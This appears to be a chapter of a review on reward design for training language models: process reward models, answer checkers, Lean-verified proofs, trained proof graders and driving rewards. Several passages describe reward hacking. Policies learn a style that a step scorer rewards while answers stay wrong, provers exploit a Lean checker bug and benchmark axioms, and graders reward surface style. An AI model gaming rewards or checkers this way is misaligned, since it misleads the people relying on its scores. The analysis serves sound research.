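Six months later, OpenAI ran the same comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and about eighty times as many labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to 12,000 competition problems from MATH, and hired people to label the steps. A step was positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. To avoid tying the labellers to one method, the researchers showed them the final answer but no reference solution.

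At first, labellers judged several alternative continuations at every step and wrote their own when all of them were bad. This was slow and repetitive, and produced only about 5 per cent of the data. The team then switched to complete solutions and let labellers stop at the first negative step. It also began showing them mostly solutions that reached the wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly, because a reward model learns little from solutions with obvious blunders. The team retrained the reward model after each of ten rounds to find more such solutions. In a simulation that used a large reward model in place of the labellers, a label on a solution chosen in a similar way was about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

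The project collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing quality checks and unfinished work left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or roughly 11 per solution. This dataset is called PRM800K.

To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that its steps were correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60 and twenty give about 0.36, so a longer solution needs higher probabilities for its steps to reach the same score. They tested this process reward model by having it pick the best of up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 problems held back from training, and its pick was right 78.2 per cent of the time. On 234 questions from recent American school and competition exams, with 100 attempts each, it picked a right answer 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for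 taking the most common answer.

Those reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a controlled comparison with small models, again using the large reward model to supply the labels. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato's team saw no such advantage because it had too few step labels, and their own curves do show a few step labels performing about as well as many outcome labels.

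Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate, from the paper that introduced GRPO, that about 20 per cent of the human labels in PRM800K are wrong. This would mean about two wrong labels in an average solution. The rate is less surprising given that the entry test admitted anyone who agreed with the researchers on at least 75 per cent of 30 trial questions. The reward model was evidently useful despite these errors.

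OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* cautioned that nobody knew how far its results would extend beyond mathematics. It also left open whether step scores make a good reward. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished attempts and deliberately did not train a policy on them, so no policy had a chance to learn what the reward model gets wrong.

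### Letting a model finish the solution

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human labellers with an automatic method that judges a step by whether a model can still reach the right answer from it. A language model completes the solution several times from the end of the step, and an answer checker compares each final answer with the reference. The step's label is the share of completions that match. A cruder version labels the step correct if any completion matches.

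Suppose a policy calculates 47 × 36 as 1,702, and a model completes its solution eight times from each step.

| Step | Completions that reach 1,692 | Label by share | Label if one success is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 × 30 = 1,410 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | correct |
| 47 × 6 = 292 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | correct |
| 1,410 + 292 = 1,702 | 0 of 8 | 0 | incorrect |

The drop from 0.875 to 0.125 shows where the mistake is. One completion still succeeded after it, perhaps because the model recalculated the false product, so the cruder version mislabels the step. The addition in the last step is correct but gets 0 because the label measures whether the solution can still succeed. The method also catches most solutions that reach the right answer by luck. If the first step is 47 × 30 = 1,400, few completions will make a later mistake that cancels it out.

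Labelling these three steps takes 24 completions. To produce as many labels as PRM800K has, the method would need about 6.4 million completions but no human labellers. The quality of the labels depends on the model that does the completing. On a hard problem, a correct step gets 0 if the model can never finish from there. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels steps in a similar way when training models to write software tests. It partly corrects for difficulty by comparing the success rate after a step with the rate before it. When people checked 450 of its labels, they changed 46, or about 10 per cent. Labelling by completion also needs a reference answer for each problem, a requirement that *ScalePRM* (2025) tries to remove by having models verify the same steps repeatedly.

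Unlike Lightman's team, Math-Shepherd used its step scores as a reward. Training Mistral-7B with PPO on these scores raised its accuracy from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH. Using the same reward model to choose among several attempts by the trained policy raised accuracy further, to 89.1 and 43.5 per cent.

### When the policy learns to please the step scorer

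Rewarding steps worked less well in later experiments. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B using GRPO with two different rewards. With an ordinary answer checker, the model scored 71.1 per cent on GSM8K and 39.8 per cent on MATH-500. With the product of the step scores as the reward instead, it scored only 31.2 and 14.2 per cent. During this second training run, the step scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers hardly changed.

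The policy had learned a writing style that this particular reward model scored highly. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by scoring the same solutions with a second process reward model, the one from Math-Shepherd. The average score was 0.51 from the reward model used in training and 0.03 from the other. The solutions were long, with neatly numbered steps and recurring stock phrases. One of them, about circles and squares drawn inside each other, looked orderly throughout but contained a basic error and ended with the wrong answer. A study that Gupta and Joshi review measured the effect of style more directly. After a policy had trained against a process reward model, rephrasing its solutions removed 43 per cent of the gain in reward.

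Training on step scores does not always cause this damage. In the same experiment, a model with seven billion parameters scored 92.0 per cent on GSM8K when trained on step scores alone, compared with 92.3 per cent when trained with the checker. This model may have had less to gain from imitating good mathematics because it could already do it. But step scores are least reliable on hard problems, where a designer would most like to use them. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scores separated right from wrong solutions fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on the harder problems used to train DAPO, where many correct solutions got low scores.

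### Keeping the answer in charge

Most recent methods therefore keep the answer checker and limit the influence of the learned scores. The simplest way is to use the scores only when the checker provides no training signal. VeriGate uses the usual GRPO advantages when a group of attempts includes both right and wrong answers, and the step scores when every attempt is wrong. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at 46 per cent of the MATH problems and 83 per cent of the DAPO problems.

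When every attempt in a group is wrong, VeriGate gives each step the sum of the scores from that step to the end, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A good early step therefore gets credit for the good steps it makes possible. But summing before normalising can also favour early steps over later ones with the same score. Suppose every attempt has three steps and the reward model scores each step 0.5. The sums are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, so the first step gets an advantage of 1.22 and the last one −1.22. DeepSeekMath's process version centres the scores before adding them up and would give all three steps 0. VeriGate still did better on MATH-500 with the sums than without them, at 41.6 against 38.4 per cent.

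The gate provided most of the protection. When Agrawal and colleagues kept the crude product of step scores but used it only in groups where every answer was wrong, accuracy on GSM8K recovered from 31.2 to 71.0 per cent. VeriGate raised the small model's average score on six benchmarks by about 3 percentage points over plain GRPO, from 24.8 to 27.8, and two thirds of that rise came from a single benchmark. The paper reports an improvement of about 20 per cent because it averages the relative gains on each benchmark. On MATH-500, Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, did better than VeriGate, scoring 44.4 per cent.

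Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, use learned scores in every group of attempts but confine them to narrow bands. Their method, HERO, uses a reward model that scores whole solutions instead of steps. HERO rescales the scores to between −0.05 and 0.05 for attempts the checker rejects and between 0.95 and 1.05 for those it accepts, so a rejected attempt cannot outscore an accepted one, however fluent it is. HERO needs the bands because the reward model can accept many wrong answers. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, the model at its most lenient setting accepted 92 per cent of the correct answers but also 46 per cent of the wrong ones. The best rule-based checker accepted 68 per cent of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

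After training on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers, Qwen3-4B averaged 62.0 per cent on four benchmarks with HERO, 58.3 with the checker alone and 56.4 with the reward model alone. Ranking only the rejected attempts raised the average from 59.4 to 61.4, more than ranking only the accepted ones, which raised it to 60.3. Some rejected attempts are correct answers that the checker failed to recognise, and a reward model can give these a little credit.

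If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, the division cancels the width of the narrow bands when every attempt in a group fails, so the bands don't limit the influence of the learned scores. In such groups, the learned scores alone determine the training signal in both HERO and VeriGate.

PROGRS avoids this by adding the scores after the division. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, first calculate the advantages from right and wrong answers as usual. They then add a bonus based on the step scores, multiplied by a fixed weight that has the same effect in every group. Correct attempts receive their full score as a bonus. For wrong attempts, the method first subtracts the average score of all wrong attempts in the group, so their bonuses sum to zero.

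One example in the paper asks for the largest possible value of (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The policy assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. Each step followed from the one before, and the solution scored 0.736. Subtracting the average score of the wrong attempts in its group, 0.643, left a bonus of 0.093 before weighting.

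Without this subtraction, fluent but wrong work can harm training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 74.9 per cent on MATH-500 with the subtraction and 67.8 without it, slightly below the 68.4 of a policy trained on answers alone with the same number of attempts. On the 2025 AIME and a set of olympiad problems, the policy trained without the subtraction also wrote longer solutions and got fewer of them right. With a seven-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS led on MATH-500 but scored 57.0 per cent on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, below the 66.0 of a baseline trained only on answers. The comparisons leave out the computation needed for scoring, and the step scorer for the smaller policy was a model several times its size.

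### Checking steps with a program

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a learned step scorer brings back the weakness that answer checkers were meant to remove. A program can check some steps instead. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared each calculation in a policy's solution with those in the GSM8K reference solution. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on this reward, on a final-answer reward, and on three mixtures of the two.

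| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Correct answers on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 53.8% |

Step credit added ten percentage points here. The name "process only" is a little misleading, because the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer, so this reward also gives credit for right answers. The dip at a weight of 0.1 is hard to interpret because there is only one figure for each setting.

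Higher accuracy did not mean better reasoning. Palandye and colleagues examined the reasoning on 45 questions and found it valid in 22 per cent of cases after training on steps alone, compared with 40 per cent after training on answers alone. Their table clearly shows this, although their abstract describes the opposite result. The policy trained on steps alone also differed most from the reference length, because it repeated steps and digressed before returning to the right calculation. The mixture with a weight of 0.1 on the answer had the highest share of valid reasoning, 60 per cent, and lost less than three points in accuracy. With only 45 questions these shares are rough, but they suggest keeping some reward for the answer even when a program can check the steps.

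Matching a reference also penalises a correct solution that uses a different method. In *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liu and Xie (2026) instead test what each step does. Their method divides a problem into subproblems, the policy writes a short Python function for each one, and hidden tests check the functions. The reward is the sum of eight parts, or zero if the attempt lacks valid formatting tags.

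| What the program checks | Most it can earn with a right answer | Most it can earn with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid formatting tags | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Functions have the required inputs and names | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Code runs | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Unit tests (specific inputs and outputs) | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Property tests (general rules the output must obey) | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Subproblems fit together | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
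| Program's output matches the stated answer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Final answer is correct | 1.50 | 0 |
| Total | 4.30 | 1.45 |

Liu and Xie chose the weights by reasoning about priorities. Tidy formatting has a small weight because it proves little, while unit tests have a larger one because they check specific results. If the answer is wrong, the policy keeps only a quarter of the credit for its code, so a wrong answer earns at most 1.45. A correct answer in valid tags earns at least 1.60, even if everything else fails. With full credit for the code, a wrong answer could earn 2.80 and outscore a correct one. Given the other weights, any share below one third would keep correct answers in valid tags ahead of wrong ones, so one quarter leaves a modest margin.

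Training can make a correct answer less likely if the attempt scores below the group's mean. Suppose four attempts earn 4.30, 1.60, 1.45 and 0.10. The second has the right answer but no working code to support it, and the third has a wrong answer but code that passes every check. The mean is 1.86, so both get negative advantages, −0.17 and −0.27 after dividing by the standard deviation. A designer who wants sound reasoning may be happy to discourage an unsupported right answer. Liu and Xie also calculate separate advantages for each subproblem, so the ranking of whole attempts does not hold for every token.

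The 0.75 for matching the program's output to the stated answer is the most doubtful value, since the policy receives all of it even when both are wrong. Liu and Xie themselves construct such a case, a probability problem in which the program fails to distinguish even from odd numbers. The program runs and its output matches the stated answer of 6/7, but the correct answer is 265/357. Testing the even case reveals the mistake.

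Training with this reward raised the share of correct answers on 400 problems from 43.3 to 67.5 per cent. The share with both a correct answer and fully working code rose from 32.3 to 52.3 per cent. But Liu and Xie did not try other weights or a reward for the answer alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reward's seven other parts.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-RL*, compared a basic reward with one that also gave credit for steps, and the extra credit helped very little. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to differentiate expressions such as sin(cos(x²)). The basic reward was 1 for a correct derivative and 0.1 for putting it in a box. To this they added 0.2 for naming the right rule of calculus, 0.3 for using the solution to a simpler subproblem, and 0.1 for each correct intermediate step. With all three additions, accuracy on the 100 test problems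 rose from 78.6 to 79.6 per cent, equivalent to one more correct answer.

Step credit had little to contribute here because the policy seldom failed every attempt at a problem. Before training, it solved 57 per cent of the problems overall and 32 per cent at the hardest level. A policy that solves a problem 32 per cent of the time fails all four attempts in a group only about 21 per cent of the time, so the answer checker usually gives the attempts different scores. If it solves a problem one time in twenty, all four attempts fail 81 per cent of the time, and partial credit could make much more difference. Even then, a designer may be able to avoid all-wrong groups more easily by other means. In the same study, presenting the problems from easy to hard instead of in random order raised accuracy by 9.4 points without requiring any judgement of the steps.

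## Rewarding whole proofs with Lean and with trained graders

Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of any two odd numbers is even. One attempt writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, adds them to get 2(a + b + 1), and concludes that the sum is even. Another notes that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16 and draws the same conclusion. Only the algebra proves the claim, but both attempts end with the statement given in the problem. An answer checker would give them the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from comparing them.

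Developers can reward whole proofs by having the policy write them in a formal language, so that a program can check every step, or by training a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. The program almost never accepts an invalid proof, but someone has to translate the problem into the formal language. Using a trained grader avoids that translation, but the grader makes mistakes that a policy may learn to exploit.

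### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. The user states a theorem and applies tactics, which are short commands that change what remains to be proved. A tactic might split a claim into two parts or call a routine that solves simple inequalities. Lean turns these commands into a complete record of the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks that record against the rules of logic. An attempt to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even by giving two examples would fail, because it leaves all other odd numbers unproved.

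The kernel could contain a bug, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages. The same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as stated follows from Lean's axioms. The kernel does not check whether the theorem is the one the user meant, or whether a person could follow the proof.

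### AlphaProof's reward

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write Lean proofs. Given the current state of a proof, its neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program tries the suggestions and follows the most promising branches until it finds a complete proof or reaches its compute limit.

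AlphaProof gives each tactic a reward of −1, so a proof of seven tactics returns −7 and shorter proofs score better. When a tactic splits the goal into parts that need separate proofs, AlphaProof counts only the longest of those proofs. The table shows the effect on three 11-tactic proofs whose first tactic splits the theorem in two.

| Tactics needed for the two parts | Return, counting only the longer part | Return, counting every tactic |
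|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | −6 | −11 |
| 4 and 6 | −7 | −11 |
| 1 and 9 | −10 | −11 |

Hubert and colleagues preferred this rule because it encourages AlphaProof to split a theorem into parts of similar difficulty.

On its own, a penalty of −1 for each tactic would favour giving up early, since an attempt that stopped after one tactic would lose only one point. AlphaProof avoids this problem by discarding failed attempts. Its network learns to reproduce the tactics in successful proofs and to predict their returns. Lean's check therefore determines which attempts the network learns from, and the penalty only steers the search towards shorter proofs. Finally, the system runs each finished proof through the standard version of Lean and confirms that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

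### Turning a million problems into Lean

AlphaProof needed millions of formal problems to practise on, and people had written only a tiny fraction of that number in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's language models, to translate problems from ordinary language. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand as examples. The model then translated problems that already had an expert version, and AlphaProof tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. Training on the translations proved equivalent improved the model further. It eventually translated about 1 million problems, each many times, which produced about 80 million Lean statements.

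Lean experts checked the model's translations of 50 olympiad problems and found 60 per cent correct overall, with 81 per cent correct in algebra and 33 per cent in combinatorics. Such errors do limited harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that can usually be proved or disproved. AlphaProof chose at random whether to try to prove a statement or its negation, and it learned from success at either. It did not return to statements it had disproved, and it gave low priority to problems that it always or never solved, much as *DAPO* filters them out.

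Nobody had to grade a proof during training, but the translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the roughly 80,000 used for the main reinforcement learning run. One TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

Experts translated the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) into Lean by hand, because a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to express in Lean that they had no working version after the first day. AlphaProof proved three of the five, after two to three days of additional training on variants of each problem. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all three proofs full marks. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal.

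### When the formal statement is wrong

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for faulty statements in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Gupta and Joshi report the main result as 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Most findings are warnings, for example about a division with no condition to rule out zero. A finding is proven when a program has established that the statement is faulty, for instance by finding a counterexample. The audit covered 13 versions of the five collections and counted a problem again in each version, so neither figure is an error rate. ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems, accounts for 208 of the proven findings. Most of these concern axioms in its files, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything.

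Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean defines both 2 − 3 and 2/0 as 0. In Lean, n − 5 is therefore never negative for any natural number n, although in ordinary arithmetic it is negative when n = 3. Other faults come from careless translation. One version of a linear algebra exercise omits the condition that a space has finitely many dimensions. A combinatorics problem had contradictory assumptions, from which Lean can derive any conclusion.

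An unprovable statement gives every attempt the same reward, so it wastes computing time but doesn't teach the policy anything false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 unprovable statements, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A statement that is too weak rewards a trivial proof as if it were a solution to the intended problem. AlphaProof's training rules reduce both problems because they let the system disprove a false statement and soon give low priority to one that it always solves.

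A bug in the checking software is more dangerous, because a policy can exploit it on any problem. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the "apply?" tactic could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend using the strictest available checks in the reward, including one for which axioms each proof relies on.

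A program can also detect some faulty statements. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still passes, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. The developers added this test after a formula about Fresnel integrals, used in optics, passed a comparison with its original even though its assumptions contradicted each other.

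Mistranslation also matters when developers use Lean to check ordinary numerical answers. One method that Gupta and Joshi review takes the policy's most common answer, translates the claim that this answer is correct into Lean, and rewards the answer only if a prover can prove the claim. Of the answers this method accepted, 84.5 per cent were correct, so about one in six was wrong despite a valid proof of the translated claim. Training still went about as well as with reference answers. For one model, the two rewards led to average scores of 35.4 and 35.6 on nine benchmarks.

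### Lean-checked proofs in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, too long for anyone to check by hand. The next day, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof as correct, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

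They could confirm the statement quickly because Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version. Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be computed efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that both proofs came with Lean versions and that Anthropic's had passed three independently written checkers.

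Research proofs often build on published results that nobody has yet proved in Lean. For the geometry paper *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), the researchers at first entered such results as assumptions. They then had an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to derive an implausibly strong theorem from these assumptions or find a counterexample to one of them. The agent did not derive the theorem, but it found false claims in two of the published sources. The researchers then began replacing the assumptions with Lean proofs, one source at a time.

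A reward based only on Lean's check doesn't depend on whether people can understand the proof. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in the Riemann proof, and that specialists are trying to extract shorter explanations from the code. A designer who wants readable proofs has to reward readability separately or use a grader that reads the proof as a person would.

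### Training a model to grade proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained such a grader for a model that writes proofs in ordinary language. The company collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof with every step clearly justified, 0.5 to a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

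A second language model, the verifier, learned to predict these scores. For each proof it writes a summary of any faults and then gives a score. Its reward, provided that it follows the required format, is

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If the verifier gives a proof 1, its reward is 0.5 when the expert gave 0.5 and 0 when the expert gave 0. Hedging with a middle score does not help. Suppose the verifier estimates a 70 per cent chance that a proof is perfect and a 30 per cent chance that it is worthless. The expected reward is 0.7 for a score of 1 and only 0.5 for a score of 0.5.

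Like an answer checker, this reward depends only on the final number, so a verifier could earn it by giving a flawed proof the correct score while reporting faults that do not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's written analyses as well, and trained a model called the meta-verifier to predict those scores. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's score.

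With this addition, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted experts' scores as accurately as before. The meta-verifier assigned these quality scores, so part of the rise may only reflect the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier scores highly.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The proof generator, which is the policy that DeepSeek ultimately wanted, trains with the verifier's score as its main reward. It also has to grade its own work. In early tests, a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. DeepSeek therefore added a term for the self-assessment:

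reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × meta-verification score

The proof score comes from the verifier, and the whole reward is 0 if the format is wrong. The table assumes the format is right and the self-assessment gets the full meta-verification score of 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator rates it 1 | Generator rates it 0.5 | Generator rates it 0 |
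|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless and nothing if the generator rates it as correct. A half-right proof earns 0.62 with an accurate rating and 0.50 with an inflated one. Shao and colleagues don't explain how they chose the two weights. One advantage of these weights, shown in the table, is that a better proof always earns more than a worse one, whatever the self-assessments. If the self-assessment carried a third of the weight or more, an accurately rated half-right proof could earn as much as a correct proof that the generator had underrated.

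The term matters most on hard problems. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are worthless and the generator rates only one of them as worthless. The rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives the correctly rated attempt an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would give a single correct answer among four. Training can still teach the generator to recognise failure when it cannot yet prove anything. The generator uses this ability after training, when it rereads its proof, fixes the faults it finds and repeats until it gives the proof full marks or runs out of tries.

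Honesty here means agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses an error, a generator that admits the error loses reward for doing so.

### Replacing the human annotators

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. DeepSeek first helped the experts by showing them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. It then noticed that checking whether a reported fault exists is easier than finding one, and automated the whole process.

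For each new proof, the verifier writes several independent analyses. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses that analysis several times, and it counts as valid if most of the assessments agree with it. The proof's label is the lowest score that any analysis gave, provided enough valid analyses gave that score. If no analysis reports a genuine fault, the label is 1. Otherwise, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

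Suppose the verifier analyses a proof eight times and DeepSeek requires two valid analyses. The verifier finds nothing wrong in five analyses and scores the proof 0.5 in the other three because of a missing case. If the meta-verifier confirms two of those three, the label is 0.5. If it confirms only one, DeepSeek sends the proof to an expert or discards it.

This procedure replaced all human annotation in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they give no figure. Repeating the analysis helps catch faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If one analysis has a 20 per cent chance of catching an error, 16 independent analyses will all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. But the analyses are unlikely to be independent, because they come from the same model. Gupta and Joshi cite a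 study in which nine different model judges made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes. If the verifier never detects a fault, the proof will be labelled 1 however many analyses the verifier generates, and the next verifier will be trained on that label.

### Who graded DeepSeek's results

Mathematical experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2's contest proofs. At the 2025 IMO, it solved five of the six problems and earned 83.3 per cent of the points, enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. It also reached gold-medal level on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, solving four problems and earning partial credit on a fifth. DeepSeek's experts also graded its proofs for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems.

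These scores required a lot of computing after training. For each contest problem, the system started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64, and on the others the generator usually identified the real faults in its proofs. This is good evidence that the verifier can recognise a correct olympiad proof, although it covers only 24 problems.

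DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier graded the other tests. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league, it gave DeepSeekMath-V2 higher scores than OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested. The same verifier had supplied DeepSeekMath-V2's training reward, so the comparison favours that model. The verifier also measured how much repeated revision helped on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist.

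### Cheaper labels for proof graders

DeepSeek relied on experts for its first labels. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to label proofs with much less human work. The team collected competition problems and had several language models write, rephrase or complete proofs. Three models then gave five verdicts in total on each proof, and the team kept the proof only if all five agreed.

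Human annotators checked these verdicts in batches. Each batch contained all the proofs that one model had written with one method for one set of problems, and the annotators sampled up to about 2.5 per cent of it. If they disagreed with the verdicts too often, the team threw out the whole batch. The team accepted 18 of 30 batches, in which annotators agreed with 94.3 per cent of the labels on average. The accepted batches, together with human-written solutions and some deliberately bad ones, provided 20,904 labelled proofs.

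The checking took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours or more for labelling everything by hand. That estimate seems reasonable, because annotators in a separate exercise needed about 90 hours for 864 proofs, and at that rate the 15,076 model-written proofs in the training set would have taken about 1,570 hours. The drawback of the faster method is that it keeps only proofs on which all five verdicts agree, so it drops many of the difficult cases from which a grader could learn most.

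Yang and colleagues trained their graders with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. Because a guess is right about half the time, training sometimes reinforced repetitive or broken reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict, and several runs collapsed soon after such text appeared. The team therefore added a language model to detect malformed text, which then received no reward. This model flagged between 0.6 and 2.0 per cent of outputs in one stretch of training. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it does not check whether the graders' criticisms are mathematically correct.

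On 238 proofs that people had labelled, training raised the accuracy of the largest grader, with 32 billion parameters, from 72.5 to 82.4 per cent, and that of the eight-billion-parameter grader from 71.6 to 76.8 per cent. The eight-billion-parameter grader's results on different kinds of error imply that it rejected about 57 per cent of wrong proofs after training, up from 44, and accepted about 90 per cent of correct ones both before and after. Its J, the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong proofs, therefore rose from about 0.35 to 0.47. As a reward function, it would still reward more than two in five wrong proofs.

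A grader can also score well on accuracy without having learned to check proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule that rejects any proof whose problem mentions a triangle and accepts other proofs only if they contain a row of three dashes. The rule was right 65 per cent of the time on a public test set and beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It works because language models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs separate sections with dashes.

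Mahdavi and colleagues then trained a grader by reinforcement learning on proofs from the same collection. On a different set of proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23 to 54 per cent. On solutions to problems with numerical answers, which they could check independently, the share rose only from 60 to 63 per cent. They suspect that the grader mostly learned to notice bad style, such as missing justifications, and became little better at judging the mathematics. A proof generator rewarded by such a grader could raise its score by fixing only the style. Yang and colleagues did not test whether a generator could exploit their graders in this way, because, like Lightman's team, they used them only to choose among finished attempts.

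## Hand-written reward functions for driving

In mathematics, an answer checker compares a result with a reference, and a proof grader looks for steps that do not follow, but a drive across town has no reference answer. A driver who runs a red light to arrive four minutes early has saved time but driven less safely, and there is no standard way to weigh one against the other. The designer has to choose how much each counts, usually by writing a formula that adds points for progress and subtracts them for collisions, lane departures and other faults.

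In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined hand-written reward functions in 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the top robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of the publications in detail and asked their authors for missing information. Of the nine reward functions they could test, seven gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway through its trip than to one that never leaves its parking space.

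### Putting every outcome on one scale

A full account of a drive would cover progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside it. Knox and colleagues point out that the people affected have different interests, so a taxi company, a regulator and a cyclist might each want different weights. The right weights may also vary with a region's driving culture.

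Even progress is hard to score. An obvious measure, the share of the route completed, gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the taxi that cancels. The value of being dropped off partway also depends on information the car is unlikely to have, such as whether the passenger is going to the chemist for a snack or for urgent medicine.

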